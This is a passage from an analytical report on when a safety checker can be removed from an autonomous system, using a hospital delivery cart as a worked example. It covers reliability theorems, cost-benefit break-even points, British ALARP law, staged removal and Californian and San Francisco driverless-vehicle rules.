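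Seasons can change the mix in the same way. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter operation. They also note that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where a future fleet will work. A cart tested from May to September has driven on few wet floors and perhaps passed none of the extra beds that fill the corridors in a bad winter.

Different surroundings can also change how the doer and checker perform, even when the task looks the same. The TIGARS golf cart used cameras and LiDAR to detect vehicles and people. When the researchers moved from simulation to a small test room, they put a panel with a picture of a car in front of the cart. The detection software often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture, and sometimes mistook other equipment for a fridge.

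The golf cart's safety monitor used LiDAR to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but in the same room it missed one or measured its distance poorly. After the researchers moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it, the cart braked much later than it should have according to the LiDAR log. Neither the blind-spot problem nor the poor detection of vehicles had appeared in simulation.

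People change their behaviour as well. In the first weeks, nurses may give the cart plenty of room. Once they have seen it stop for everyone, they may step out in front of it without looking, which raises the share of hard trips. Trips can also get easier over time. Bishop and colleagues suggest that roads may gradually become more benign as automated vehicles become more common.

### Carrying evidence across a change

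Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think that critics could reasonably call IEC 61508 too harsh for accepting past use as evidence only when the system and its conditions are identical. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

Theorems on "confidence in improvement" answer this for changes that probably made the system no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system A and a new system B. Before testing B, the assessor states a confidence *φ* that it is no worse:

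P(pfd of B ≤ pfd of A) = *φ*

The value of *φ* might come from records of how often similar repairs made things worse. If the assessor knows that A's pfd is *a*, the expected pfd of B is at most

1 − *φ*(1 − *a*)

With probability *φ*, B is at least as reliable as A, and otherwise it might fail on every demand. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and *φ* is 0.9, the upper bound on B's probability of failure per demand is about 0.1. Nearly all of that comes from the 10 per cent chance that B is less reliable than A.

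Testing B quickly lowers the bound, but only to a certain level. In another of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that B is no worse.

| Demands B has handled without failure | Upper bound on B's expected pfd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

The bound stays at or above 0.001 however long B runs without failing, because the assessor has claimed nothing better for A, and B may be no better than A. If the assessor also gives A a 50 per cent chance of never failing, 10,000 failure-free demands lower the bound to 0.000037, and more can lower it further.

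Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A is too optimistic if they start with the same beliefs about B as about A and then update them on B's tests. If A was bad, B might be just good enough to pass the tests and still fail later. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected pfd after 100,000 failure-free demands is 0.000026, whereas this method gives about 0.000009.

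Salako and colleagues extend the method to combine failure-free records from both systems. Their example is a self-driving car that must be at least as safe as the average human driver. A record from an earlier version can reduce how far the new version must drive, if the assessor is confident enough that the new version is no worse.

Beyond about 500 million miles, however, a longer record for the old version lowers confidence in the new one. The old version now looks excellent, but nothing the assessor has stated rules out a new version that just misses the target. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this result absurd. They recommend looking for evidence that rules out that possibility, and warn against choosing whichever assumptions give the most favourable result.

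### Why removal fails the condition

One of Salako and colleagues' examples is close to a temporary pair. System A works alone, and system B is the same system with an independent safety monitor that can intervene. A would also have failed on any demand where B fails dangerously, so B's pfd is no higher than A's, whatever the two values are. A doer's record without a checker can therefore support a claim about the doer with a checker, though some doubt remains because an added safety device occasionally makes a system more dangerous.

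Removing the checker reverses the example, so A is now the doer with its checker and B is the doer alone. Unless the checker causes mishaps of its own, B fails wherever A fails and also wherever the checker would have prevented a mishap, so B is no worse than A only if the checker has nothing to prevent. For a useful checker, *φ* is therefore close to zero, and with *φ* = 0 the first bound becomes 1. The theorem is then consistent with the doer failing on every trip, however good the pair's record was.

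If the checker causes more mishaps than it prevents, removing it is an improvement and the condition can hold. To show this, the hospital would need evidence of how often the checker causes mishaps and how often it prevents them.

Otherwise, the hospital has to restate its evidence so that it covers the doer alone, counting every justified intervention as a failure. A is then the doer under the conditions of the supervised period, and B is the same doer under the conditions after removal. Littlewood and colleagues believe that their results apply directly to one system moving between two environments, provided the new environment is no more demanding than the old. They give the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning. Its engineers reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

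Restating the evidence may still not be enough, because both sets of theorems assume failure-free records. They no longer apply to the doer after a single justified intervention. A hospital that has logged seven such interventions can estimate the doer's failure rate from the count, but it can't use these theorems to claim more.

### States the doer meets for the first time

Removing the checker may also make conditions harder for the doer. Because a working checker brakes first, the supervised record contains almost no examples of the doer steering at full speed with a detected person closer than 1.3 metres. If the developers trained the doer on those trips, it had almost no such examples to learn from. After removal, the doer has to handle these situations itself.

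False interventions also leave part of the doer's behaviour untested. In the earlier example, 463 stops in a million trips were clearly needless. The cart stopped on the real trips, and replay covers only a few seconds of what the doer would have done instead. Without the checker, the doer would have carried on, perhaps into a narrow gap between a bed and a linen trolley that it had never had to pass through. Removing the checker would lead to hundreds of these untested situations per million trips, far more than the number of collisions the checker had prevented.

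People's habits may outlast the checker. If the hospital disconnects the sensor and the cart looks the same, nurses who have learned to step in front of it have no reason to stop. Suppose the share of hard trips has risen from 1 to 2 per cent by the time the doer works alone. The hospital expected a mishap on about 0.00011 of trips, but the actual rate is 0.00021. The formula for the added risk, *pc*, is still correct for the trips on which the hospital measured it, but a larger share of trips are now hard.

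Difficult tests can supply some of the missing evidence. Salako and colleagues describe a test environment that contains more of the demand types on which the system is most likely to fail, while keeping the demands within each type the same as in real use. The sum of *tᵢqᵢ* is then higher in testing than in service, so the test results are conservative. The hospital could close a corridor, switch off the checker's authority and send the cart towards dummies that appear at short range, some on the floor. But if the doer recognises a foam dummy more easily than a patient under a blanket, the demands within that type differ from those in real use, and the results may be too optimistic.

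## Weighing the saving against the added risk

Even if the hospital knew exactly how many collisions its checker prevents, it would still have to decide whether that number is low enough to do without the checker. One way to decide is to compare expected costs. The argument has six premises:

1. Removing the checker saves a sum *s* on each trip. This covers only costs that stop when the checker goes, including the delays from needless stops.
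2. The checker causes mishaps of its own on a fraction *f* of trips, each doing harm *h* on average. Removal prevents them.
3. Removal adds mishaps at the rate of justified interventions, *pc*.
4. Somebody can put a money value on the harm of an added mishap, *H* on average.
5. Nothing else of value changes.
6. The hospital should choose the option with the lower expected total cost, whoever bears it.

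If all of these hold, removal pays when

*s* + *fh* > *pcH*

The harm the checker itself causes is often a small part of the total. In the earlier example, it caused two collisions with porters per million trips. At 5,000 euros per collision, that costs one cent per trip. Delays matter if needless stops are frequent. If one trip in 50 has a needless stop that takes 5 euros of staff time, the delays cost 10 cents per trip.

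### Two break-even points

Suppose each cart makes 10,000 trips a year, and the hospital values the harm of a mishap at 5 million euros, as if every collision killed somebody. Keeping a distance sensor costs 2,000 euros per cart a year, or 20 cents per trip. If we ignore any harm the checker causes, removing the sensor breaks even when *pc* × 5 million euros equals 20 cents, so the break-even *pc* is 0.00000004. A human supervisor costs 60,000 euros per cart a year, or 6 euros per trip, which raises the break-even *pc* to 0.0000012.

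The hospital can show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one of these figures by completing enough trips without a justified intervention. The number of trips needed is about three divided by the figure.

| | Distance sensor | Human supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per trip | 0.20 euros | 6 euros |
| Break-even rate of justified interventions | 0.00000004, or one in 25 million trips | 0.0000012, or one in 830,000 trips |
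| Trips needed without one | 75 million | 2.5 million |
| Cart-years | 7,500 | 250 |
| Time for 20 carts | 375 years | 12.5 years |

Cheap checkers are the hardest to justify removing. Removing the sensor saves so little that even one extra death in 25 million trips would cancel the saving.

The hospital spends 15 million euros on either checker while it gathers the evidence, which is three times the harm of one mishap. It pays 20 cents on each of 75 million trips for one checker, or 6 euros on each of 2.5 million trips for the other. A fleet that will spend less than 15 million euros on checkers over its whole working life can never collect enough evidence to remove them.

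A hospital could require only a third as many trips if it based the decision on its best estimate of the failure rate instead of asking for 95 per cent confidence, but this relies on a prior that nobody could justify for a learned controller. The prior treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start, which makes the expected rate after *n* clean trips about 1/*n*.

A removal that breaks even can still cause a lot of harm. A hospital that removed the supervisors from 20 carts at exactly the break-even rate would save 1.2 million euros a year and cause, on average, about one death every four years.

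### Losing the alarm

The fifth premise is false, because a checker also reveals when the doer has got worse. Suppose an update makes the doer fail dangerously once in 10,000 trips. With 20 carts, the first failure comes after about 18 days on average. If the checker has been removed, the hospital will learn about the fault when a cart hits somebody. A checker with 99 per cent coverage will almost certainly stop the cart before that happens, which alerts the hospital to the fault so that it can withdraw the update.

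No published study appears to have put a price on this loss of information, but the example gives a rough estimate. The sensors on 20 carts cost 40,000 euros a year. They pay for themselves if they turn the first collision after a bad update into a harmless stop once in 125 years. A hospital that installs several updates a year would struggle to show that bad updates are rarer than that. The break-even calculation misses this benefit because it takes *pc* from a record made before the update.

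### Rare, severe harms

The cart moves at walking pace, so valuing every collision at 5 million euros is far too pessimistic. Suppose instead that 99 collisions in 100 cause a bruise valued at 1,000 euros, and the other one kills a frail patient. The average harm per collision is then about 51,000 euros, and 98 per cent of it comes from the single death.

With this average, removing the supervisor breaks even at about one justified intervention in 8,500 trips. The hospital would need only about 25,000 clean trips, which 20 carts make in less than seven weeks. But if one collision in 20 is fatal, the hospital would need about 125,000. It has almost no way to measure the share of collisions that are fatal from its own records, because a good checker prevents nearly all collisions. Even if it had a record of 30 collisions, and one collision in 100 is fatal, there would be about a three-in-four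 chance that the record included no deaths.

With the milder figures, the same record can support opposite decisions. Suppose a sensor on one cart and a supervisor on another have each made seven justified stops in a million trips. Removing either adds about 36 cents of expected harm per trip. That is more than the 20 cents saved by removing the sensor but much less than the 6 euros saved by removing the supervisor, so the calculation favours keeping the sensor and removing the supervisor.

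If a cart has both the sensor and the supervisor, the supervisor prevents only the collisions that the sensor would have missed. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) describes the same dependence between safety measures on oil platforms. An expensive measure may be worth its cost by itself but not once a cheap one is in place.

### Who saves and who gets hurt

The calculation weighs the hospital's savings against injuries to patients, visitors and porters as if the same people received the savings and suffered the injuries. A hospital that counted only its own losses could justify removing the supervisors much sooner. In the earlier case where every mishap does 5 million euros of harm, if the hospital pays the first 100,000 and its insurer pays the rest, removing the supervisors breaks even for the hospital at 0.00006 justified interventions per trip. Showing that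 the rate is below this takes 50,000 clean trips, or three months with 20 carts, instead of 12.5 years.

Each month of delay also costs the hospital 100,000 euros for twenty supervisors, so managers have a strong reason to call the evidence sufficient early. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, sees the same problem with automated vehicles. He considers the main ethical issue to be who decides when to deploy them and on what evidence, and describes "huge pressure for aggressive deployments" with no independent technical oversight.

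### The British "reasonably practicable" test

British law requires more than breaking even. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". People in the field usually say that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, applies the same tests under both phrases.

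The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE doesn't consider whether a particular employer can afford the precaution, so a hospital could not cite a tight budget. If a case goes to court, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, as TÜV Rheinland's *ALARP* (2018) points out.

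UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view for pipeline operators, expresses the test as a ratio. An employer may reject a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". For the cart, removal would then have to satisfy

*s* + *fh* > factor × *pcH*

No court has set a value for the factor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reports figures that a former head of HSE suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. These were up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher public risks. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, from 2006, sets a minimum of six for oil and gas installations, where one accident can kill many people.

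| Disproportion factor | Clean trips before removing the sensor | Clean trips before removing the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 million | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 225 million | 7.5 million |
| 10 | 750 million | 25 million |

The hospital's 5 million euros may already include some of this margin. HSE valued preventing one death at about 1.65 million pounds in 2008, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide to chemical and other major hazards. Under the same guide, inspectors can raise the factor if there is a hospital near the site, because patients are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable. The guide doesn't cover delivery carts, but a frail patient is also more likely to be badly hurt by one.

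A favourable ratio is not enough, because HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument and cannot be used to undermine good practice. HSE also expects employers to vary their assumptions. If the hospital valued a mishap at 1 million euros instead of 5 million, it could justify removing the supervisor after 500,000 clean trips. At 10 million euros, it would need 5 million clean trips.

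The risk to any one person also has limits. Oil & Gas UK cites HSE's suggested maximum annual risk of death, which is one in 1,000 for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. At the supervisor's break-even rate, 20 carts would be expected to kill 0.24 people a year. If a tenth of that risk fell on a porter who works in the busiest corridor, the porter's risk would be 24 times the limit for a worker. If all of it were spread evenly over 10,000 patients and visitors, each person's risk would be well within the limit for the public.

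### Arguing backwards from cost

Some operators apply the test in reverse to justify losing a safeguard they already have. Suppose a cart's sensor breaks a year before the cart is due for replacement, and a new sensor costs 3,000 euros. The hospital might argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate for one year of protection. Oil & Gas UK calls this argument "reverse ALARP" and rejects it. In its view, if the operator once installed the safeguard, repairing it is good practice. It makes an exception if the original reason for the safeguard has changed, for example because the hazard no longer exists.

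Guidelines from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) allow employers to relax controls when circumstances change, provided that risks remain as low as reasonably practicable. They also say that the law prevents HSE from accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular to inspectors that HSE has since withdrawn, stated that "relaxation of control measures will be exceptional". Its two examples were new evidence that a substance is much less toxic than people had thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

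An economist might object that this makes safety depend on history. If two hospitals have the same carts and risks, it seems odd that one must keep a sensor that the other doesn't have to buy. Part of the difference is real, because the first hospital has already paid for its sensors and the second would have to buy and fit them. For this reason, HSE accepts that an old plant may not need everything a new one does. Arguments for removal also warrant suspicion for a practical reason, which is that the operator usually supplies the figures and always receives the saving. In its offshore principles, HSE tells assessors to look especially closely at risk calculations that justify leaving a measure out.

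None of this guidance covers checkers that an operator intended to be temporary. The hospital's best argument would be that it installed the checker because nobody knew how the doer would behave, and that the record now shows how it does, much as new evidence might show a substance to be less toxic. The argument is stronger if, before the first trip, the hospital wrote down its reason for the checker and the evidence it would require to remove it. It fails if the main change is in the hospital's budget. Calling the extra risk short-lived would not help much, since ONR doesn't generally accept short duration as a sufficient justification.

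HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, so they may change, but it doesn't intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

### One total or several limits

The British approach combines a comparison of costs with limits that no saving can override. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues for several such limits. He treats being safer overall than a human driver as only a starting point. Developers should also:

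- avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people;
- avoid driving negligently;
- follow industry safety standards;
- fix specific dangerous defects;
- address ethical and equity concerns;
- build lasting trust, partly by stating in advance what evidence a release requires.

One of his reasons is that an average depends on which drivers and cars it includes. Alcohol or drugs are involved in 28 per cent of American road deaths, and a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old. A car that beats the average of all these drivers may still be less safe than a sober adult in a modern car. An average can also hide an increase in deaths among children or disabled pedestrians.

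His other main reason is that people don't judge individual acts by averages. A driver with an excellent record still isn't allowed to run a red light. American regulators also order recalls for particular faults, such as rolling through stop signs, without working out whether the car is safer overall.

The case for a single net-benefit test is that each additional requirement can block a change that would leave fewer people hurt. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, people die while the other requirements delay deployment. A single total also makes trade-offs visible, whereas a list of separate requirements provides no way to decide between two that conflict.

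Suppose the cart's checker prevents two collisions with patients in every million trips, but its sudden stops cause five equally serious collisions with porters. Removing it would prevent three injuries overall. Koopman's rule against increasing any group's risk would forbid this, because patients would be worse off. A defender of net benefit would reply that following the rule would leave three more people injured to protect one group. HSE would also offset the two risks if they came from the same hazard. Koopman could answer that the hospital has other choices, such as making the checker brake more gently, and that the rule gives it a reason to look for them.

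On delay, Koopman points out in his slides that the long-term safety is an aspiration while the short-term risk is real. According to a student's notes on the discussion after his 2023 talk, he added that it is wrong to put other road users at greater risk just to get automated vehicles onto the road sooner. Supporters of a net test could meet some of his concerns by giving more weight to harm to vulnerable people, or by requiring a large margin. According to the same notes, Koopman wanted automated vehicles to be 100 times better than human drivers, with a factor of ten for uncertainty and another ten for the redistribution of risk. But a margin wouldn't satisfy his objection to negligence, because a car that runs a red light is at fault however safe it is on average.

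The argument from delay is much weaker for removing a checker than for introducing automated cars. Unless the checker causes more harm than it prevents, removing it saves money but not lives. A hospital could argue that spending the 1.2 million euros a year on nurses might prevent more deaths than the supervisors do. This is a serious argument for net benefit, but it depends on the hospital spending the money on the wards and having evidence about nurses as good as the evidence it demands about its carts.

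## Removing the checker in stages and putting it back

An operator can remove the checker in stages instead of from every cart on the same day. It can give up part of the protection, watch what happens, and then either give up more or restore what it removed. The stages differ in how much protection the operator gives up and in what it learns about the doer. The hospital cart figures in this section are worked examples, not measurements.

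### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the checker records its verdicts but cannot apply the brake, so the hospital sees what the doer does when nothing stops it. In the earlier example, the checker stopped the cart 500 times in a million trips, and replay left 30 of those stops unresolved. Shadow operation resolves such cases because the hospital can see whether the cart hits somebody.

Gathering this evidence means allowing collisions to happen. At 1,000 trips a day, the seven clear cases alone would mean a collision about every five months. Shadow operation therefore suits a late stage, when replay has already shown that nearly all the stops are unnecessary.

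A checker that logs stops without executing them still provides the alarm that full removal would lose. The one in the example would log a stop about every two days. If the log shows five a day after an update, the hospital can withdraw the update, perhaps before anyone gets hurt. But the connection to the brake is no longer used, so a fault there will stay hidden unless somebody tests it.

Human checkers cannot work this way, because no attendant should watch a cart roll into a patient without pressing the button. The nearest equivalent is to have a person review the doer's decisions afterwards. This is too late to prevent a collision, but it can still prevent harm that takes days to develop, such as from a wrong prescription.

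### Checking a random share of trips

The hospital could send an attendant on only 5 per cent of trips, chosen at random. This saves most of the wages, and the accompanied trips fairly represent the rest as long as staff can't pick the quiet ones. But evidence builds up 20 times more slowly. Suppose the doer fails dangerously ten times in a million trips, an attendant catches 99 per cent of these failures, and the carts make 1,000 trips a day.

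| | Attendant on every trip | Attendant on 5% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanied trips per day | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average wait for a justified intervention | 101 days | 5.5 years |
| Mishaps expected per year | 0.04 | 3.5 |
| Trouble-free time needed to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 | 300 days | 16 years |

The sample takes 5.5 years to produce one justified intervention, and in that time the unaccompanied carts would hit about 19 people. The sample is also slow to reveal a bad update. If an update makes the doer fail once in 10,000 trips, an attendant will see the first failure after about 200 days and about 19 collisions.

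Random checking is therefore a poor way to learn about failures that everyone notices anyway, and much more useful for failures that nobody would otherwise see, such as near misses in an empty corridor.

### Easy conditions first

In the earlier example of easy and hard trips, the doer failed mostly on the 1 per cent of trips where somebody was crouching or lying on the floor. Removing the checker from all trips would add about 80 mishaps per million, but removing it only from the easy 99 per cent would add about ten.

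The hospital can't know in advance whether somebody will be on the floor, so it has to choose by place and time where to remove the checker. It might start with service corridors at night, which patients rarely use. Choosing this way reduces the benefit, because some hard trips will still occur there.

A good record on easy trips is almost no evidence about hard ones, so success at night is no reason to remove the checker during the day. The supervised record also becomes misleading, because once only hard trips have a checker, the rate of justified interventions on supervised trips rises from 80 to 7,000 per million even though the doer hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore keep a separate count for each kind of trip from the beginning.

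### A cap on unsupervised carts

A cap on unsupervised carts limits the harm that wrongly removing the checker can do before the hospital notices. If the doer fails ten times per million trips, 20 unsupervised carts will hit somebody every 100 days on average, and five carts every 400 days. The cap doesn't make each trip safer, and with five carts the hospital gathers evidence about the doer alone a quarter as fast. The confidence horizon is one basis for deciding when to raise the cap.

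The cap also keeps the removal reversible. A hospital with five unsupervised carts needs to find only five attendants if something goes wrong.

### One remote supervisor for several carts

One supervisor in a control room can answer calls for help from several carts. If each cart needs help 2 per cent of the time, a supervisor with ten carts will already be busy when about 17 per cent of calls arrive. With 20 carts, the figure is 32 per cent. This assumes that the calls are independent, but a fire alarm or a broken lift could stop many carts at once.

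A more serious weakness is that a cart calls the supervisor only when its doer detects a problem. If the doer has classified a patient as a laundry bag, the cart will not call. Coverage of such failures is close to zero unless the supervisor happens to be watching that cart's video. Even then, a half-second delay in the link lets the cart roll another 0.75 metres. The log of calls does not measure the rate of justified interventions, because it records only the difficulties the doer detected.

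*Order to Adopt*, the driverless-vehicle rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, distinguishes two remote roles. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, while a remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal. Assistants must also be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. The manufacturer has to explain how it decides how many assistants must be available, but the rules don't limit the number of vehicles per assistant.

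### Why the hospital should fix the rule in advance

Suppose the hospital plans to remove the checker after 300,000 trips without a justified intervention. A doer that needs one every 100,000 trips on average has only a 5 per cent chance of completing the first 300,000 without one. But if the hospital restarts the count after each justified intervention, with no limit on restarts, the same doer will probably pass eventually.

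| Time spent waiting, at 1,000 trips a day | Chance that this doer has produced a clean run of 300,000 trips |
|---|---|
| 300 days | 5% |
| 600 days | 20% |
| 3 years | 40% |
| 5 years | 61% |

Each restart can seem reasonable at the time, because the developers have usually just repaired the fault that caused the intervention. If the repairs work, the old failures matter less. If they don't, restarting only gives the hospital another chance to get through a year without an intervention by luck.

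In a Bayesian calculation that uses the whole record, the reason for stopping doesn't matter, but the restarted count leaves out every intervention before the clean run. The hospital can keep the simpler method if it decides beforehand how many attempts to allow, or requires a longer run. Requiring 500,000 clean trips instead of 300,000 keeps this doer's chance of passing within three years below 5 per cent.

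### A sample rule

Suppose the carts have both a distance sensor and attendants, and the hospital wants to withdraw the attendants. The earlier figures give a saving of 6 euros per trip. If one collision in 20 is fatal, withdrawing the attendants breaks even at about one justified intervention in 42,000 trips. A disproportion factor of three tightens that to one in 125,000. Before the count starts, the hospital could write down a rule like this:

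| Part of the rule | What the hospital commits to |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Fewer than one justified intervention by an attendant in 125,000 trips, with 95% confidence |
| Minimum exposure | 375,000 trips in a row without one, over at least 12 months, with the same version of the doer; unresolved cases count as justified |
| Second attempt | Allowed once, and needs 600,000 trips |
| Excluded conditions | The physiotherapy ward, visiting hours, wet floors, and the first 30 days after any update |
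| Decision to remove | The head of patient safety and the chief engineer must both agree in writing; neither may control the attendants' budget |
| Decision to reinstate | Either of them can order it alone |
| Automatic reinstatement | Any collision with a person, two near misses within 30 days, or a failed brake test |
| Deadline | The carts stop at once and stay parked until the attendants are back |

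Two people must agree to remove the attendants, but one person can restore them, because an unnecessary month of supervision costs only money. The 30 days after an update cover only about 30,000 trips, which is enough to detect an update that makes the doer much worse but not one that makes it slightly worse. If the supplier changed the doer every month, the hospital would never complete the 375,000 trips. It would have to freeze the software or justify counting trips made before each update.

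The triggers for bringing the attendants back have to fit the threshold for removing them. A doer that only just met the threshold would hit somebody about every 125 days, so the attendants would return about three times a year. With a doer ten times better, they would return about every three and a half years. If they return much more often than the hospital expected, the hospital probably removed them too early.

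### What the hospital has to keep

A right to reinstate the checker is of little use if the hospital can no longer do so. To reinstate an automatic checker, the hospital has to keep the sensor, its mounting and wiring, and the connection to the brake. If it buys new carts without these parts, it can reinstate the checker only on the old ones.

The software also has to remain compatible. A later version of the doer might send commands in a format the old checker can't read. A change in how the hospital uses the carts can also make the old checker unsuitable, and this is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital raises the top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second after removing the checker. The cart now needs 1.33 metres to brake and may roll 0.4 metres before the brake engages. With the same 0.25 metres for error, the checker should act at almost 2 metres. If the hospital switched it back on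 with the old limit of 1.3 metres, it would brake too late. Running the checker in shadow after every update would reveal some of these problems in time.

Attendants take other jobs and lose practice. If the hospital keeps four of its 20 attendants on call, it gives up 240,000 euros of the 1.2 million it hoped to save each year. It also needs porters who can deliver meals and medicines while the carts are parked. A hospital that has dismissed its porters will be reluctant to stop the carts, even when its rule requires it.

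### Positive Trust Balance

Koopman and Wagner designed their positive trust balance for a circular problem: only large-scale operation can show whether a self-driving car is safe enough for large-scale operation. They imagine a developer with 10 billion miles of simulation, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests. A type of event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent even from the recorded data. There may be many such types, so together they could be common. Their answer has four parts:

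1. **Validation before deployment.** The developer does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable.
2. **Engineering rigour.** It follows safety standards and avoids known bad practices, such as training a system on the data meant for validating it.
3. **Feedback from operation.** It monitors the system, investigates near misses as well as crashes, and fixes their causes.
4. **Safety culture.** Among other things, it doesn't set low initial goals on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

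The third part relies on safety performance indicators, which are operational measurements tied to claims in the safety case. Some count harm that has already happened, while others give earlier warning. If the cart's safety case claims that the doer slows at blind corners, one indicator could be the share of blind corners it takes at more than 1 metre per second. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent would show that the claim was failing, even if the cart had hit nobody.

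Part of this argument doesn't apply to removing a checker. A developer can reduce the remaining uncertainty only by deploying the system, but a hospital with a working checker can gather most of its evidence with the checker still in place. Removing the checker also weakens the feedback. For example, one recommended indicator compares near misses in road tests with the mishaps that the human operator prevented, and nobody can make that comparison once the operator is gone.

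Some evidence can be gathered only by removing the checker, such as how the doer copes in situations where the checker always used to brake first. Koopman and Wagner allow small pilots to gather evidence if the developer already expects each pilot to be safe enough. That reasoning can support a small, closely monitored removal with the checker in shadow mode. It doesn't support removing the checker just because the hospital could put it back, which would be the same mistake as relying on later updates to fix bugs.

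### San Francisco's proposed stages

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes a sequence of stages from supervised testing to driverless service throughout the city. It caps fleet size and starts with easy conditions.

| Stage | Vehicles per 250,000 residents | Main limits | Miles needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | Few | None |
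| Driverless pilot | 50 | Evenings, mainly low-density areas, 25 mph, fair weather | 2 million with a driver |
| Driverless commercial 1 | 100 | The same | 1 million driverless |
| Driverless commercial 2 | 500 | Midday and evenings, outside the urban core, 35 mph, fair weather | 2 million driverless |
| Driverless commercial 3 | 1,000 | Few | 5 million driverless |

To advance, a company must also stay below 132 damage-only collisions, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. These limits are placeholders based on national figures for human drivers. The regulator may put a company that exceeds a limit on provisional status, return it to an earlier stage or revoke its permit.

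Staying within the limits on harm over so few miles cannot show that a car is safe. After a million driverless miles without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 300 injuries per 100 million miles, four times the limit. SFCTA acknowledges that the framework is mainly for managing risk, not proving safety.

The framework also limits takeovers by safety drivers, but only to one every 200 miles, and it doesn't separate justified ones from the rest. A company could log 10,000 takeovers in its 2 million supervised miles and still qualify for the driverless pilot. If one in 1,000 of them had prevented a collision, removing the driver would add 500 collisions per 100 million miles.

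SFCTA tested the framework on simulated data for an invented company, Omicron. After 309,000 driverless miles, Omicron had one damage-only collision, a rate of 324 per 100 million miles, which put it on provisional status. It then had to report a falling rate every quarter. But a rate based on one collision falls as the cars drive more miles, and Omicron's would drop below 132 after a total of about 760,000. Omicron could therefore recover without improving anything, as long as it had no second collision.

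Later, Omicron had to wait to enter the last stage until its rate of unplanned stops longer than two minutes fell to 12,297 per 100 million miles, just under the limit of 12,500. For a count of that size, chance typically moves the rate by about 250 in either direction. Moving on as soon as the rate drops below the limit therefore risks mistaking a chance dip for a real improvement, though these stops matter less than injuries.

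The framework has no legal force. SFCTA published it in September 2025 as a concept and plans further consultation. The state issues the permits, and the city has little control over the vehicles on its streets.

### California's current rules

California's binding rules require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules' adoption on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others over the following months.

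For a driverless testing permit, the California DMV text requires 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver for an ordinary car, 10,000 for a low-speed vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy truck. An ordinary car needs at least 100,000 miles in total before driverless commercial deployment, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

These distances are far too short to establish a collision rate. If a car drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, its injury rate could still be as high as 6,000 per 100 million miles, or 80 times SFCTA's placeholder for human drivers. The permit conditions also set no maximum rate of collisions or takeovers. Instead, manufacturers must submit a safety case, and the department can refuse a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define this term.

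The rules are stricter about reporting. A manufacturer must report every time a test driver took over because of a relevant system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. The regulator therefore sees these takeovers before the company filters them through replay. This requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect.

California also provides for putting the checker back. The department can reduce the fleet, the area or the hours of operation, or require a test driver in the car under certain conditions. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard, and it lifts the restriction once the manufacturer shows that it has dealt with the problem. A driverless testing permit is valid only while the company also holds a permit for testing with a driver, so the company can legally go back to supervised testing. To extend driverless testing to new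 areas, road types or hours, the company needs at least 25,000 miles of testing with a driver.

### Utah's prescription trial

In Utah, the doer is an AI system that renews prescriptions, and the checker is a physician. The health technology company Doctronic may use the system to authorise 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system may not start new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs.

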